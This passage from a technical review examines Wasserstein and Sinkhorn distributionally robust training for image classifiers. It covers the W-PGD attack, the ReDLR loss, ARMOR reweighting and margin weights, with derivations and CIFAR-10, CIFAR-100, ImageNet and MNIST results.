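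Bartl and colleagues require p to be strictly between 1 and infinity. At p = 1, moving a small share of the probability a long way uses no more of the budget than moving all of it a little, so the worst case can depend on the loss far from the data. Their theorem also assumes a continuous gradient and a strictly convex norm in the formula, which rules out the sum of absolute values. Bai and colleagues state a version for general norms that assumes only that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that its rate of change is bounded. They say this version follows from the earlier theorem and its proof, but the assumption is slightly too weak. For example, the loss |x| is Lipschitz and rises by ρ from a data point at zero, but it has no gradient there. A ReLU network has many such kinks, although an image will rarely fall exactly on one.

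### From the formula to an attack

The attack of Bai and colleagues, called W-PGD, applies the rule repeatedly in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{proj}_\rho\Big(x^t + \alpha\, h\big(\nabla_x \ell(x^t,y)\big)\,\big(\|\nabla_x \ell(x^t,y)\|_*/\Upsilon\big)^{q-1}\Big),$$

where h gives the direction of steepest ascent. The projection brings the whole perturbed data set back into the Wasserstein ball by shrinking all the perturbations by a common factor. In principle this requires the optimal matching between original and perturbed images. To save computation, Bai and colleagues match each image with its own perturbed copy. This can only overstate the distance, so the attack stays within its budget. At p = ∞ the update is that of PGD, provided that the projection is the usual pixelwise clipping.

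The loss matters more here than in a pointwise attack because it also determines how the budget is divided among images. Cross-entropy is a poor choice because its gradient with respect to the logits is much larger for an image that the network badly misclassifies than for one that it classifies correctly with confidence. If the logits are about equally sensitive to changes in either image, an attack at p = 2 uses most of its budget on the image that is already misclassified.

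Bai and colleagues therefore modified the logit-based loss in AutoAttack, known as the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Their rectified version, ReDLR, is

$$\mathrm{ReDLR}(Z,y) = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{Z_y - \max_{k\ne y} Z_k}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}} & \text{if the network is right},\\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Once an image is misclassified, its gradient is zero and the attack stops spending budget on it.

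### RobustBench networks under a shared budget

Bai and colleagues attacked top RobustBench networks on the CIFAR-10 test set with 50 steps at p = 2. They measured the size of a perturbation either in the maximum norm, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, or in the Euclidean norm, with a budget of 0.5. The average accuracies were:

| Norm | AutoAttack, pointwise | W-PGD, cross-entropy | W-PGD, DLR | W-PGD, ReDLR |
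|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| Euclidean | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

A shared-budget adversary is at least as strong as a pointwise one, so the 79.00% accuracy under DLR reflects a failure of the attack. Only ReDLR produced the drop in accuracy that the theory predicts.

The two kinds of attack also rank networks differently. In the maximum norm, a 2020 network by Chen and co-authors and a small 2021 network by Addepalli and co-authors had similar accuracy under the pointwise attack, at 51.56% and 51.06%, but the shared-budget attack reduced these to 29.66% and 42.91%. A 2023 WideResNet-70-16 by Wang and co-authors had the best pointwise score but fell from 70.69% to 55.17%, while a 2021 network of the same size by Gowal and co-authors fell from 66.11% to 59.34%. The original TRADES network fell from 53.08% to 40.05%. Pointwise tests therefore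 miss real differences between networks, unless W-PGD works less well on some of them.

### Reaching the boundary as cheaply as possible

W-PGD allocates the budget according to slope, but accuracy depends on how far each image is from being misclassified. An adversary that maximizes errors should start with the images that need the smallest perturbations to flip and continue until the budget runs out. Suppose half the images need a perturbation of 4 brightness levels and the other half need 10. A pointwise adversary with a radius of 8 flips only the first half. An adversary with a shared budget at p = 2 can flip all of them and reduce accuracy to zero, because the average squared distance is (16 + 100)/2 = 58, which is within the budget of 8² = 64.

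Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build an attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. From each correctly classified image, their search steps towards a few of the most likely wrong classes until the predicted label changes, then repeatedly halves the interval to find a closer point on the boundary. A linear program then determines how much of each image's probability to move to the points the search found. It can split one image's probability between two destinations, which W-PGD cannot do.

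They tested one ResNet-18 per dataset, including one for ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracy at p = 2 in the maximum norm, with AutoAttack's pointwise result for comparison. For the fourth column, the linear program redistributes the probability over points from W-PGD runs at one and four times the budget and over refined boundary points.

| Dataset and budget | AutoAttack, pointwise | W-PGD | W-PGD points, redistributed | New search, redistributed |
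|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 55.54% | 46.71% | 31.42% | 25.19% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 27.68% | 14.52% | 8.14% | 4.09% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 25.26% | 15.26% | 8.29% | 2.65% |

The W-PGD score of 46.71% is close to the 46.58% that Bai and colleagues reported for what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 network, so a weak rerun of their attack doesn't explain the lower scores. Across ten CIFAR-10 networks, the new search reduced average accuracy to 29.5%. Even these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because the search may miss closer boundary points.

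Le and colleagues also proved that a lower Wasserstein robust loss need not mean higher robust accuracy. The two always rank classifiers in the same order only if the loss is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, plus a constant that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition. Suppose there are two classes and the adversary can't change the predicted probabilities. One classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.501 on every example, so it makes no errors and has a loss of 0.691. Another gives it 0.499 on 99% of the examples and almost 1 on the rest. This classifier is wrong on 99% of the examples, but its average loss is lower, at 0.688.

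Their theorem holds for every p from 1 to infinity, so it applies to PGD training as well as the shared-budget version. It covers all possible classifiers, including extreme ones that training might seldom produce. But Le and colleagues found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with lower cross-entropy under their attack had higher classification error.

### TRADES with a shared budget

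In their 2023 paper, Bai and colleagues proposed two training methods but tested neither. One adds ρΥ to the ordinary loss as a penalty on large input gradients, and the other trains on images perturbed by a single step of the new attack. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, developed the second idea into a version of TRADES:

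$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathrm{CE}(p(x),y)\big] + \beta \sup_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\big[L(p(x),p(x'))\big].$$

The supremum is over all pairings π of inputs with perturbed copies for which the root-mean-square distance between input and copy is at most ρ. Each pair includes the original input, as the triples in UDR do.

The sensitivity formula doesn't work with the usual TRADES penalty because the KL divergence has zero gradient at the clean image, which makes Υ zero. Near that image, the divergence grows with the square of the distance, and so does the budget used when p = 2. Under a quadratic approximation, the whole budget would therefore go to the image with the highest curvature, moving it far beyond the range in which the approximation holds.

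Bai and colleagues avoid this by using ReDLR for the attack, because it had given stronger attacks in their earlier work. ReDLR is flat on misclassified images, so these images would contribute no gradient in training. For training they therefore use the cross-entropy between the two predictions, which equals a KL divergence plus the entropy of the target prediction. The entropy term also rewards confident predictions. Because the attack and training use different losses, the method, like the original MART, doesn't minimize the worst case of its own training loss.

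It is unclear which label the attack uses. ReDLR is defined on logits and a label, but in the training algorithm its arguments are two predictions. If the attack uses the true label, it doesn't perturb images that the network already misclassifies. Leaving such images unperturbed sharply reduced robustness in the experiment that motivated MART. Using the network's prediction on the clean image as the label would avoid this problem.

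A shared budget is also awkward to enforce in training, because Υ depends on the whole training set and changes with every update of the weights. For each batch B, the algorithm does the following:

1. It estimates Υ from a random 10% of the training set and moves its running value towards the new estimate by a fraction η.
2. It gives the batch a budget $\rho_B = \rho\,\Upsilon_B/\Upsilon$, where $\Upsilon_B$ is the sensitivity on that batch.
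3. It runs a 20-step W-PGD attack on the batch within $\rho_B$.
4. It updates the weights using the clean and perturbed images.

If the weights stay fixed, the batch budgets combine to give the full budget. At p = 2, Υ² is the average of the $\Upsilon_B^2$ over equal-sized batches, so the average of the $\rho_B^2$ is ρ².

The batch shortcut weakens the shared-budget attack. The TRADES network's accuracy was 57.6% under the full shared-budget attack, 64.0% under the batch version and 70.6% under the pointwise attack. All three scores are much higher than the network's test scores elsewhere in the paper, perhaps because this comparison used training images.

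The step size may weaken the attack further. Each step is a twentieth of the budget, so if the attack rescales its steps by the current gradients, 20 steps can use the full budget only if every image keeps moving in the same direction and the relative sizes of the images' movements stay the same. In PGD training, Mądry and colleagues used steps that added up to nearly twice the radius, which left much more room for such changes.

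### Fine-tuning five pretrained networks

Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five WideResNets from RobustBench for up to 20 epochs, using only CIFAR-10 images, β = 6 and a budget of 8 brightness levels. The original TRADES network and a 2024 network by Chen and Lee had previously used only the CIFAR-10 training images. A 2020 network by Gowal and co-authors had used additional photographs, and two 2023 networks, one by Cui and co-authors and one by Wang and co-authors, had each used 20 million synthetic images.

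They either replaced the last layer with a random one and trained only that layer, or added a little noise to all the weights and trained the whole network. With two learning rates and two values of η, this gave eight configurations per network. The table shows the best configuration for each network, with accuracy before and after fine-tuning. Both attacks take 20 steps. The pointwise attack uses the cross-entropy loss, and the shared-budget attack uses ReDLR.

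| Network | Clean | Pointwise | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92, 83.71 | 57.05, 59.99 | 42.99, 50.53 |
| Chen and Lee, 2024 | 86.54, 85.44 | 60.14, 62.12 | 43.76, 53.42 |
| Gowal, 2020 | 89.48, 85.93 | 66.44, 63.39 | 50.99, 52.14 |
| Cui, 2023 | 92.16, 88.88 | 70.92, 68.71 | 53.16, 58.02 |
| Wang, 2023 | 92.44, 91.45 | 70.62, 69.19 | 52.14, 55.93 |

Accuracy improved mainly under the attack used in training. For every network, shared-budget accuracy rose, by 1.2 to 9.7 points, and clean accuracy fell, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. Pointwise accuracy rose only for the two networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone. It fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the other three, so the abstract's statement that fine-tuning maintains pointwise robustness is too generous for them.

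Even where both scores rose, the shared budget may not be the reason. Bai and colleagues didn't fine-tune the same networks with ordinary TRADES for the same number of epochs. That control might show that any further adversarial training helps an older network. It might also support the explanation Bai and colleagues favour for the drops in the other three networks' scores, which is that fine-tuning used a smaller dataset than the original training.

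All four runs that trained the whole TRADES network improved both scores, with shared-budget accuracy between 45.2% and 50.5%, so the gains don't depend on choosing one particular configuration. For the Gowal network, only one of the eight configurations beat the original shared-budget score, by 1.15 points. Bai and colleagues chose the epoch for each run using 10,000 images set aside from the CIFAR-10 training set, but the pretrained networks had probably already been trained on those images.

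For the Cui and Wang networks, retraining only the last layer gave the best results. This leaves the internal features unchanged. A new last layer can move the decision boundary further from some images, but it also changes the gradients that W-PGD uses to divide its budget. A higher score could therefore mean that the network is harder to fool or that the attack divides its budget less effectively.

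Le and colleagues' attack could help separate these explanations. On their CIFAR-10 network, it lowered accuracy to 21.5 points below the W-PGD score, a difference more than twice the largest gain from fine-tuning. The pointwise scores also need a stronger test. On the TRADES, Gowal and Wang networks, the 20-step attack gave accuracies 3.3 to 4.0 points above the AutoAttack scores that Bai and colleagues listed in 2023. Fine-tuning could have left that gap unchanged or widened it, and the reported pointwise gains are only 2 to 3 points.

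Bai and colleagues suggest protecting against both adversaries by training from scratch with one penalty for each, but they leave this for later work because of the computation it requires.

### The formula at 8 brightness levels

Bai and colleagues checked the first-order formula in 2023 by using it to estimate robust accuracy without an attack. Let W and C be the average losses on misclassified and correctly classified images. When the adversary causes a correctly classified image to be misclassified, the loss rises by about W − C. The fall in accuracy is therefore at most about (V(ρ) − V(0))/(W − C), and replacing the numerator with its first-order estimate, ρΥ, makes this bound fast to compute. For 100 images on a WideResNet-34-10, computing the bound and running a one-step attack took about half a second in total, compared with 456 seconds for AutoAttack.

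For pointwise attacks at radii of 2 and 4 levels, the resulting lower bounds on accuracy were below the accuracies measured under PGD. At 8 levels, some bounds were higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack, so they were not valid. Bai and colleagues explain that this radius is outside the linear range for most of the networks, so the formula underestimates the loss.

The error in the linear estimate can be large for cross-entropy loss. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, and a perturbation lowers the difference between the two logits by 5. The loss rises by 0.91, compared with a linear estimate of 0.05, and the network now gives the wrong answer.

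For a smooth loss and p = 2, we can bound the error of the linear estimate. If the gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance, the estimate for a move of length t is off by at most Ht²/2. The average of t² is at most ρ², so ρΥ differs from the true rise by at most Hρ²/2, a bound that quadruples when the budget doubles, while the estimate only doubles.

Bartl and colleagues also proved that, to first order in the budget, moving away from the minimizers of the ordinary loss does not lower the worst-case loss. For very small budgets, robust training can therefore do little more than pick the least sensitive of those minimizers. In practice, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 loses several points of clean accuracy for a large gain in robustness, which suggests that its budgets are well above this range.

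W-PGD depends less on the formula than the accuracy bound does, because it recomputes the gradients after every small step. It can still divide the budget badly. For example, an image whose loss is flat at first and steep later gets little budget at the start and may never reach the steep part. The fine-tuning algorithm relies on the formula more directly, since it sets each batch's budget from gradients at the unperturbed images and uses that budget for the whole attack.

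*Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) extends the result of Bartl and colleagues with an explicit second-order term. For a smooth loss, comparing this term with ρΥ would indicate the budget at which the linear estimate begins to fail. The comparison would be less informative for a ReLU network, because its gradient jumps between linear pieces and the curvature at an image may be a poor guide to the loss 8 levels away.

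## Can a robust objective reweight examples as well as perturb them?

A transport cost determines how far each training example moves, but every example keeps the same weight, 1/n, in the average loss. Birrell and Ebrahimi added a divergence that also lets the adversary reweight the examples, and the worst case gives the most weight to those with the highest adversarial loss. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their networks beat the corresponding baselines under AutoAttack by 0.2 to 5.4 points. The smallest gain was over the only CIFAR-10 baseline they ran themselves. When perturbations must stay within a ball and the strength of reweighting is fixed, their objective is equivalent to PGD training with a steeper loss function.

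### A divergence that combines both changes

UDR's adversary can't shift weight from one training example to another, while a KL ball allows new weights but no new images. Birrell and Ebrahimi combine the two kinds of change in an optimal-transport-regularized divergence,

$$D^c(Q\,\|\,P) = \inf_R\big\{D(R\,\|\,P) + W_c(R, Q)\big\}.$$

The adversary first reweights the training examples, turning P into an intermediate distribution R, and then moves the reweighted examples to form Q. The divergence D(R‖P) measures the first step, and the transport cost W_c(R, Q) measures the second. D^c is the infimum of their sum over all R. The adversary can skip either step, so D^c is never larger than W_c(P, Q) or D(Q‖P).

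D can be any f-divergence. For weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ on the training examples, it equals $\frac1n\sum_i f(n w_i)$, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence, $\sum_i w_i\log(n w_i)$, which is zero when the weights are equal and log n when all the weight is on one example.

Birrell and Ebrahimi call the resulting training methods ARMOR. These methods minimize the worst expected loss over all distributions $Q$ with $D^c(Q\,\|\,P) \le \rho$, so $\rho$ limits the combined amount of reweighting and transport.

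### Perturbing first, then weighting

As in the earlier dual, a multiplier λ replaces the budget, so the adversary maximizes the expected loss minus λ times the cost of reweighting and perturbing the examples.

The first step is to perturb each example. Its best destination doesn't depend on its weight, so we can solve the transport problem before choosing R:

$$L_i(\lambda) = \sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(z') - \lambda\,c(z_i, z')\big\}.$$

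The second step is to choose the weights. For the KL divergence, the adversary maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i L_i - \lambda\sum_i w_i\log(n w_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

At the maximum, moving a little weight from one example to another brings no gain, so $L_i - \lambda\log w_i$ must be the same for every i. This makes $w_i$ proportional to $e^{L_i/\lambda}$. Substituting these weights gives the full dual:

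$$\sup_{Q:\,D^c(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i(\lambda)/\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

The dual variable λ now penalizes transport and is also the temperature of the weights. A higher λ makes perturbations smaller and weights more even.

In the two-point example, suppose both clean losses are zero and each point can move a distance of at most 1. The steep example then has an adversarial loss of 3 and the shallow one a loss of 1, for an average of 2. At temperature 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the weighted average is 2.76.

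| Temperature λ | Weights | Weighted average loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55, 0.45 | 2.10 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.73, 0.27 | 2.46 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.88, 0.12 | 2.76 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.98, 0.02 | 2.96 | 0.60 |

If moving examples within the ball uses none of the budget, the last column also gives the budget for which that temperature is optimal. Reweighting raises the average loss by giving the steep example more weight, without moving it beyond the radius.

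Other divergences can remove examples altogether. For the α-divergence with α = 2, the weights are

$$w_i = \frac1n\max\Big(\frac{L_i - m}{\lambda},\,0\Big),$$

with the threshold m set so that they sum to 1. Losses of 3 and 1 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25 at λ = 2, but 1 and 0 at λ = 1. An example with zero weight can return later in training if its loss rises above the threshold.

### Settings that return the standard losses

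The objective reduces to PGD training or TRADES when it uses the corresponding risk function from UDR, a cost of zero for moves inside the perturbation ball and infinity for moves outside it, and a budget of zero. The adversary can still move every input to the worst point of its ball, because those moves have zero cost, but changing any weight would exceed the budget. In the dual, λ goes to infinity and the logarithm of the average exponential becomes the plain average.

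MART again fits imperfectly. Birrell and Ebrahimi maximize its original training function over the ball, so without reweighting they get only the previously described upper bound on the MART loss.

For a general transport cost, multiplying both the cost and the budget by a factor r and letting r fall to zero removes the budget for reweighting but leaves the budget for transport unchanged in its original units. Multiplying only the cost by r and letting r grow leaves only reweighting of the clean examples. Birrell and Ebrahimi proved both limits for compact data spaces and upper semicontinuous losses, and they tuned r and ρ in their experiments.

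### Reweighting as a change of loss

With a hard ball and a fixed temperature, minimizing the logarithm of an average is the same as minimizing the average itself. If the loss is the cross-entropy, $e^{L/\lambda}$ equals $p_y^{-1/\lambda}$, so the training problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x_i)} p_{y_i}(x')^{-1/\lambda}.$$

This is PGD training with a different loss. At λ = 1, the loss is the reciprocal of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The attack's target stays the same, because the perturbation that lowers this probability most maximizes both the new loss and the original one. The loss changes when λ changes during training.

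For a small KL budget $\rho$, the worst-case loss exceeds the average loss by about $\sqrt{2\rho V}$, where $V$ is the variance of the adversarial losses across examples. Reweighting therefore penalizes uneven losses. It can't lower the average adversarial cross-entropy on the training set below what exact PGD training would reach, but making the losses more even could reduce errors on new images.

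Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, wanted a more even loss because robustness differs between classes. They cite a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 49% on average but only 14% for the weakest class. Their weights maximize the weighted adversarial loss minus a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient, which gives the same exponential weights. The attack may use a different loss from training, so this formulation could accommodate the original MART. They report a gain of 3.5 points against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, mostly from vulnerable examples.

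ARMOR normalizes its weights within each batch, so an example's weight depends on which others are in the batch, and in a batch of 128 no example can count for more than 128 times its usual weight. Sow and colleagues also address this problem with small batches, by keeping a running average across batches.

Other formulations differ mainly in how they limit perturbation and reweighting. The loss in *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (2023) has one limit for input perturbations, a separate KL limit to protect against statistical error, and a third parameter for tampered training data. When the last two are zero, it equals the PGD training loss. A 2023 framework by Blanchet, Kuhn and co-authors extends the transport cost to cover changes in weight. Birrell and Ebrahimi note that, for f-divergences, it leads to the same dual as their own formulation.

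### Guarantees for new data

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, bounded the gap between the smallest worst-case loss on n training examples and the smallest one under the true distribution. For optimal transport alone, the probability that the gap in either given direction exceeds a complexity term by more than s is at most $e^{-2ns^2/B^2}$, where B is an upper bound on the loss. With 50,000 images and a loss of at most 10, setting this bound to 5% gives an s of about 0.055. The complexity term depends on the set of networks considered and shrinks as n grows under suitable assumptions, but for large networks such terms are often too large to be informative.

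Birrell and Shen's bound for transport with reweighting requires discrete labels and adds a failure probability for each label. They cover TRADES and MART in the transport-only case by treating the clean copy of the input as part of the label. Doing the same with reweighting would give almost every image its own label, and the added probabilities would make the bound useless. The bound therefore suits reweighted PGD training without a clean term, but not reweighted TRADES or MART.

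### ARMOR on image classifiers

Birrell and Ebrahimi mostly kept the settings of the UDR experiments: ResNet-18, ten attack steps per image, and a radius of 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Each pair of percentages below compares a method with its ARMOR version under the same nominal transport cost.

| Dataset | Method | Clean, without and with ARMOR | AutoAttack, without and with ARMOR | Gain under AutoAttack |
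|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | UDR version of PGD training | 81.7, 80.3 | 48.4, 48.6 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 80.8, 80.8 | 49.1, 51.8 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 81.9, 81.0 | 48.2, 50.6 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | UDR version of PGD training | 73.5, 70.5 | 41.9, 43.8 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 68.1, 67.1 | 46.7, 49.9 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 68.1, 65.5 | 44.8, 50.2 | 5.4 |

The abstract reports smaller gains for TRADES, 1.9 and 2.1 points, because it compares ARMOR with the UDR version of TRADES. That comparison mixes two changes, since UDR softens the ball and ARMOR's version of TRADES keeps it hard.

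The gains above may not come from reweighting alone either. Birrell and Ebrahimi tuned and trained the ARMOR versions themselves but copied the TRADES and MART baseline scores. On CIFAR-10, ARMOR scored only 0.2 points higher than their own run of UDR. They say they ran the UDR code on CIFAR-100 too, but all three UDR scores on that dataset match the published ones exactly.

Under a 200-step PGD attack on CIFAR-100, ARMOR gained 0.6 points with TRADES and 2.3 with MART, much less than under AutoAttack. Hidden gradients would produce the opposite pattern. The copied AutoAttack scores come from only 1,000 images, so sampling error may explain part of the difference.

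ARMOR also mixed the loss on the original training data into the objective. In tests on MNIST, a small convolutional network trained with PGD at a radius of 0.1 reached 97.10% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack at the same radius.

| Divergence in ARMOR | Perturbed data only | With original data added |
|---|---|---|
| Rényi | 97.46% | 97.32% |
| α-divergence | 97.31% | 98.05% |
| KL | 97.68% | 98.11% |

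With the α-divergence, 0.74 points of the 0.95-point gain over PGD training appeared only when the original data were added. The remaining 0.21 points are close to the sampling error of each score, about 0.17 points on 10,000 digits.

In the most direct test of reweighting, Birrell and Ebrahimi gave a fraction b of the objective to the reweighted loss and the rest to the unweighted average, which keeps every weight at or above (1 − b)/n. As b fell to zero on MNIST, clean and robust accuracy dropped markedly, which they take as evidence that the weights matter. But ordinary PGD training also weights examples equally, and it reached 99.15% clean accuracy in their own tests, so the drop may reflect settings that suited only the reweighted method. They report no such test on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

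### Margin weights and MART's confidence weight

An earlier method chose its weights by a formula instead of deriving them from a worst case. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, multiplied each adversarial loss by

$$e^{-\kappa m}, \qquad m = p_y(x') - \max_{k\ne y} p_k(x').$$

The margin m is positive when the network classifies the perturbed input correctly, so mistakes get the largest weights. The attack also maximizes the weighted loss. Zeng and colleagues call the weights learnable because they change with the network, but the strength κ is a fixed setting.

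MART's factor, $1 - p_y(x)$, has a similar form but depends on the clean input, whereas the ARMOR and margin weights depend on the perturbed one. MART's factor also multiplies only the divergence penalty, while ARMOR weights an example's entire loss, including any clean cross-entropy. ARMOR's version of MART uses both weights. The table compares the three formulas for two classes, with the ARMOR weight before normalization.

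| Probability of the correct class | ARMOR with KL and cross-entropy, λ = 1 | Margin weight, κ = 2 | MART factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7.1 | 0.99 |

MART and the margin weight mostly separate confident correct predictions from the rest. The KL weight grows without limit as the network becomes more confident in a wrong answer, which makes it sensitive to mislabelled images. At λ = 1, if the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.001 for one image in a batch of 128 and 0.5 for each of the others, that one image gets 80% of the batch's total weight.

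### The attacks behind the margin-weight gains

Zeng and colleagues measured their main gains against a non-uniform attacker, who picks test images with probability proportional to their margin weights. They also used a uniform attacker, who picks every image with equal probability, as in ordinary robust accuracy. The table gives ResNet-18 accuracies on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack with radius 0.031, with κ = 1 for the non-uniform attacker.

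| Training | PGD on cross-entropy: uniform, non-uniform | PGD on a margin loss: uniform, non-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 49.29%, 25.09% | 45.63%, 17.62% |
| With margin weights, κ = 0.1 | 49.53%, 26.49% | 45.62%, 18.53% |
| TRADES | 53.38%, 33.36% | 49.50%, 25.64% |
| With margin weights, κ = 2 | 54.10%, 36.36% | 48.95%, 25.70% |

For TRADES, the 3-point gain against the non-uniform attacker nearly disappeared when PGD maximized a margin loss, and ordinary robust accuracy fell by about half a point. With a weaker setting, κ = 0.1, ordinary robust accuracy still rose by 0.84 points under that attack.

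The non-uniform score also depends on how confident the network is. If a network classifies half the perturbed images correctly with a margin of 0.8 and the other half wrongly with a margin of −0.8, it scores 3.9% against an attacker with κ = 2. Halving all the margins raises the score to 16.8% without changing any prediction. This effect could explain part of the largest gain, which was on MNIST. There, margin weights with κ = 2 raised the score of TRADES against such an attacker from 52.15% to 66.71%, while ordinary robust accuracy fell from 95.59% to 95.20%.

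## What does entropic regularization put in place of the worst-case perturbation?

Entropic regularization replaces the worst-case perturbation with a probability distribution over many perturbations, giving more weight to those that raise the loss most. Each training example keeps a total weight of 1/n, whereas ARMOR moves each example to one perturbed point and then adjusts the example's weight. The maximum in the loss becomes a smooth average. With a hard perturbation ball and thousands of pixels, this average can fall far short of the maximum unless a temperature setting is very low.

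### The Sinkhorn distance

An ordinary transport plan can send all of an example's probability to a single destination. The Sinkhorn distance, which Marco Cuturi introduced in 2013 as a faster substitute for the Wasserstein distance, adds a charge for concentrating it. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, built a robust objective on this distance, the first by their account. They define it as

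$$W_\eta(P,Q) = \inf_{\gamma}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[c(z,z')\big] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\Big[\log\frac{d\gamma(z,z')}{dP(z)\,d\nu(z')}\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here ν is a reference measure on the possible destinations, and η is the entropy weight, which the Sinkhorn papers write as ε. The first component of a coupling has to follow P, so a coupling amounts to one distribution of destinations, $\gamma_i$, for each example $z_i$. The second term is then η times the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\gamma_i\,\|\,\nu)$. It is zero if every $\gamma_i$ equals ν, and it grows as the $\gamma_i$ become more concentrated. (If ν is ordinary volume, whose total isn't 1, the term can also be negative.)

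If ν has a density, leaving the training images unchanged makes the entropy term infinite, so the Sinkhorn ball, the set of all Q with $W_\eta(P,Q) \le \rho$, doesn't contain the training set. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) describes the general form of this bias, which is that the regularized distance from a distribution to itself isn't zero.

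The plan with the lowest regularized transport cost moves each example $z_i$ to a random point drawn from a distribution $K_i$, whose density relative to ν is proportional to $e^{-c(z_i,z')/\eta}$. If $c$ is half the squared Euclidean distance and ν is ordinary volume, $K_i$ is Gaussian noise around the example with variance η in each coordinate. At the smallest budget that allows at least one distribution, the robust objective is therefore ordinary training on noisy copies of the examples.

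A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 brightness values. With η = 0.001, the noise on each value has a standard deviation of 0.032, about the size of the usual perturbation radius. Allowing this noise requires a budget of 7.8, of which only 1.5 is transport cost. The rest is the entropy term, so the budget of a Sinkhorn ball is not an average distance.

### Solving for the distribution

In terms of the $\gamma_i$, the adversary's problem is

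$$\max_{\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{\gamma_i}[\ell(z')] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\gamma_i}[c(z_i,z')] + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma_i\,\|\,\nu)\Big\} \le \rho.$$

Wang, Gao and Xie derive the dual in three steps.

1. As in the Wasserstein dual, replacing the budget with the dual price λ leaves a separate problem for each example. Write $h_i(z') = \ell(z') - \lambda\,c(z_i,z')$ for the loss at a destination minus the charge for getting there, and $T = \lambda\eta$ for the temperature. The problem for example i is then to maximize
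$$\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[h_i] - T\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\,\|\,\nu).$$

2. Let $\gamma_i^*$ be the distribution whose density relative to ν is
$$\frac{1}{Z_i}\exp\Big(\frac{\ell(z') - \lambda\,c(z_i,z')}{T}\Big), \qquad Z_i = \mathbb{E}_{z'\sim\nu}\big[e^{h_i(z')/T}\big].$$

3. Writing out the two divergences shows that, for every γ,
$$\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[h_i] - T\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\,\|\,\nu) = T\log Z_i - T\,\mathrm{KL}(\gamma\,\|\,\gamma_i^*).$$
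The last divergence is never negative and is zero only at $\gamma = \gamma_i^*$. The best distribution is therefore $\gamma_i^*$, and the maximum is $T\log Z_i$.

Putting the examples back together gives

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\eta(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n T\log\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim\nu}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\ell(z')-\lambda\,c(z_i,z')}{T}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

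These steps prove only that the left side is at most the right. To prove equality, Wang, Gao and Xie take the λ that minimizes the right side. If this λ is positive, the derivative of the right side is zero there. That derivative is the budget minus the amount the $\gamma_i^*$ use, so the $\gamma_i^*$ use the whole budget, and their expected loss equals the value of the dual.

The regularized dual differs from the Wasserstein dual only in what replaces the supremum over destinations. ARMOR's dual has similar exponential weights, but its logarithm is outside the average over examples instead of inside it, which makes the objective larger. Wang, Gao and Xie identify this larger objective as the worst case over a KL ball around the noisy training data, which lets the adversary also shift weight between examples.

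The temperature falls as λ falls, so it is near zero when the adversary has more budget than it uses. *Regularization for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2022) also allows an entropy penalty in the objective itself, with weight κ. The temperature is then κ + λη, which stays positive even at λ = 0.

### How the maximum returns

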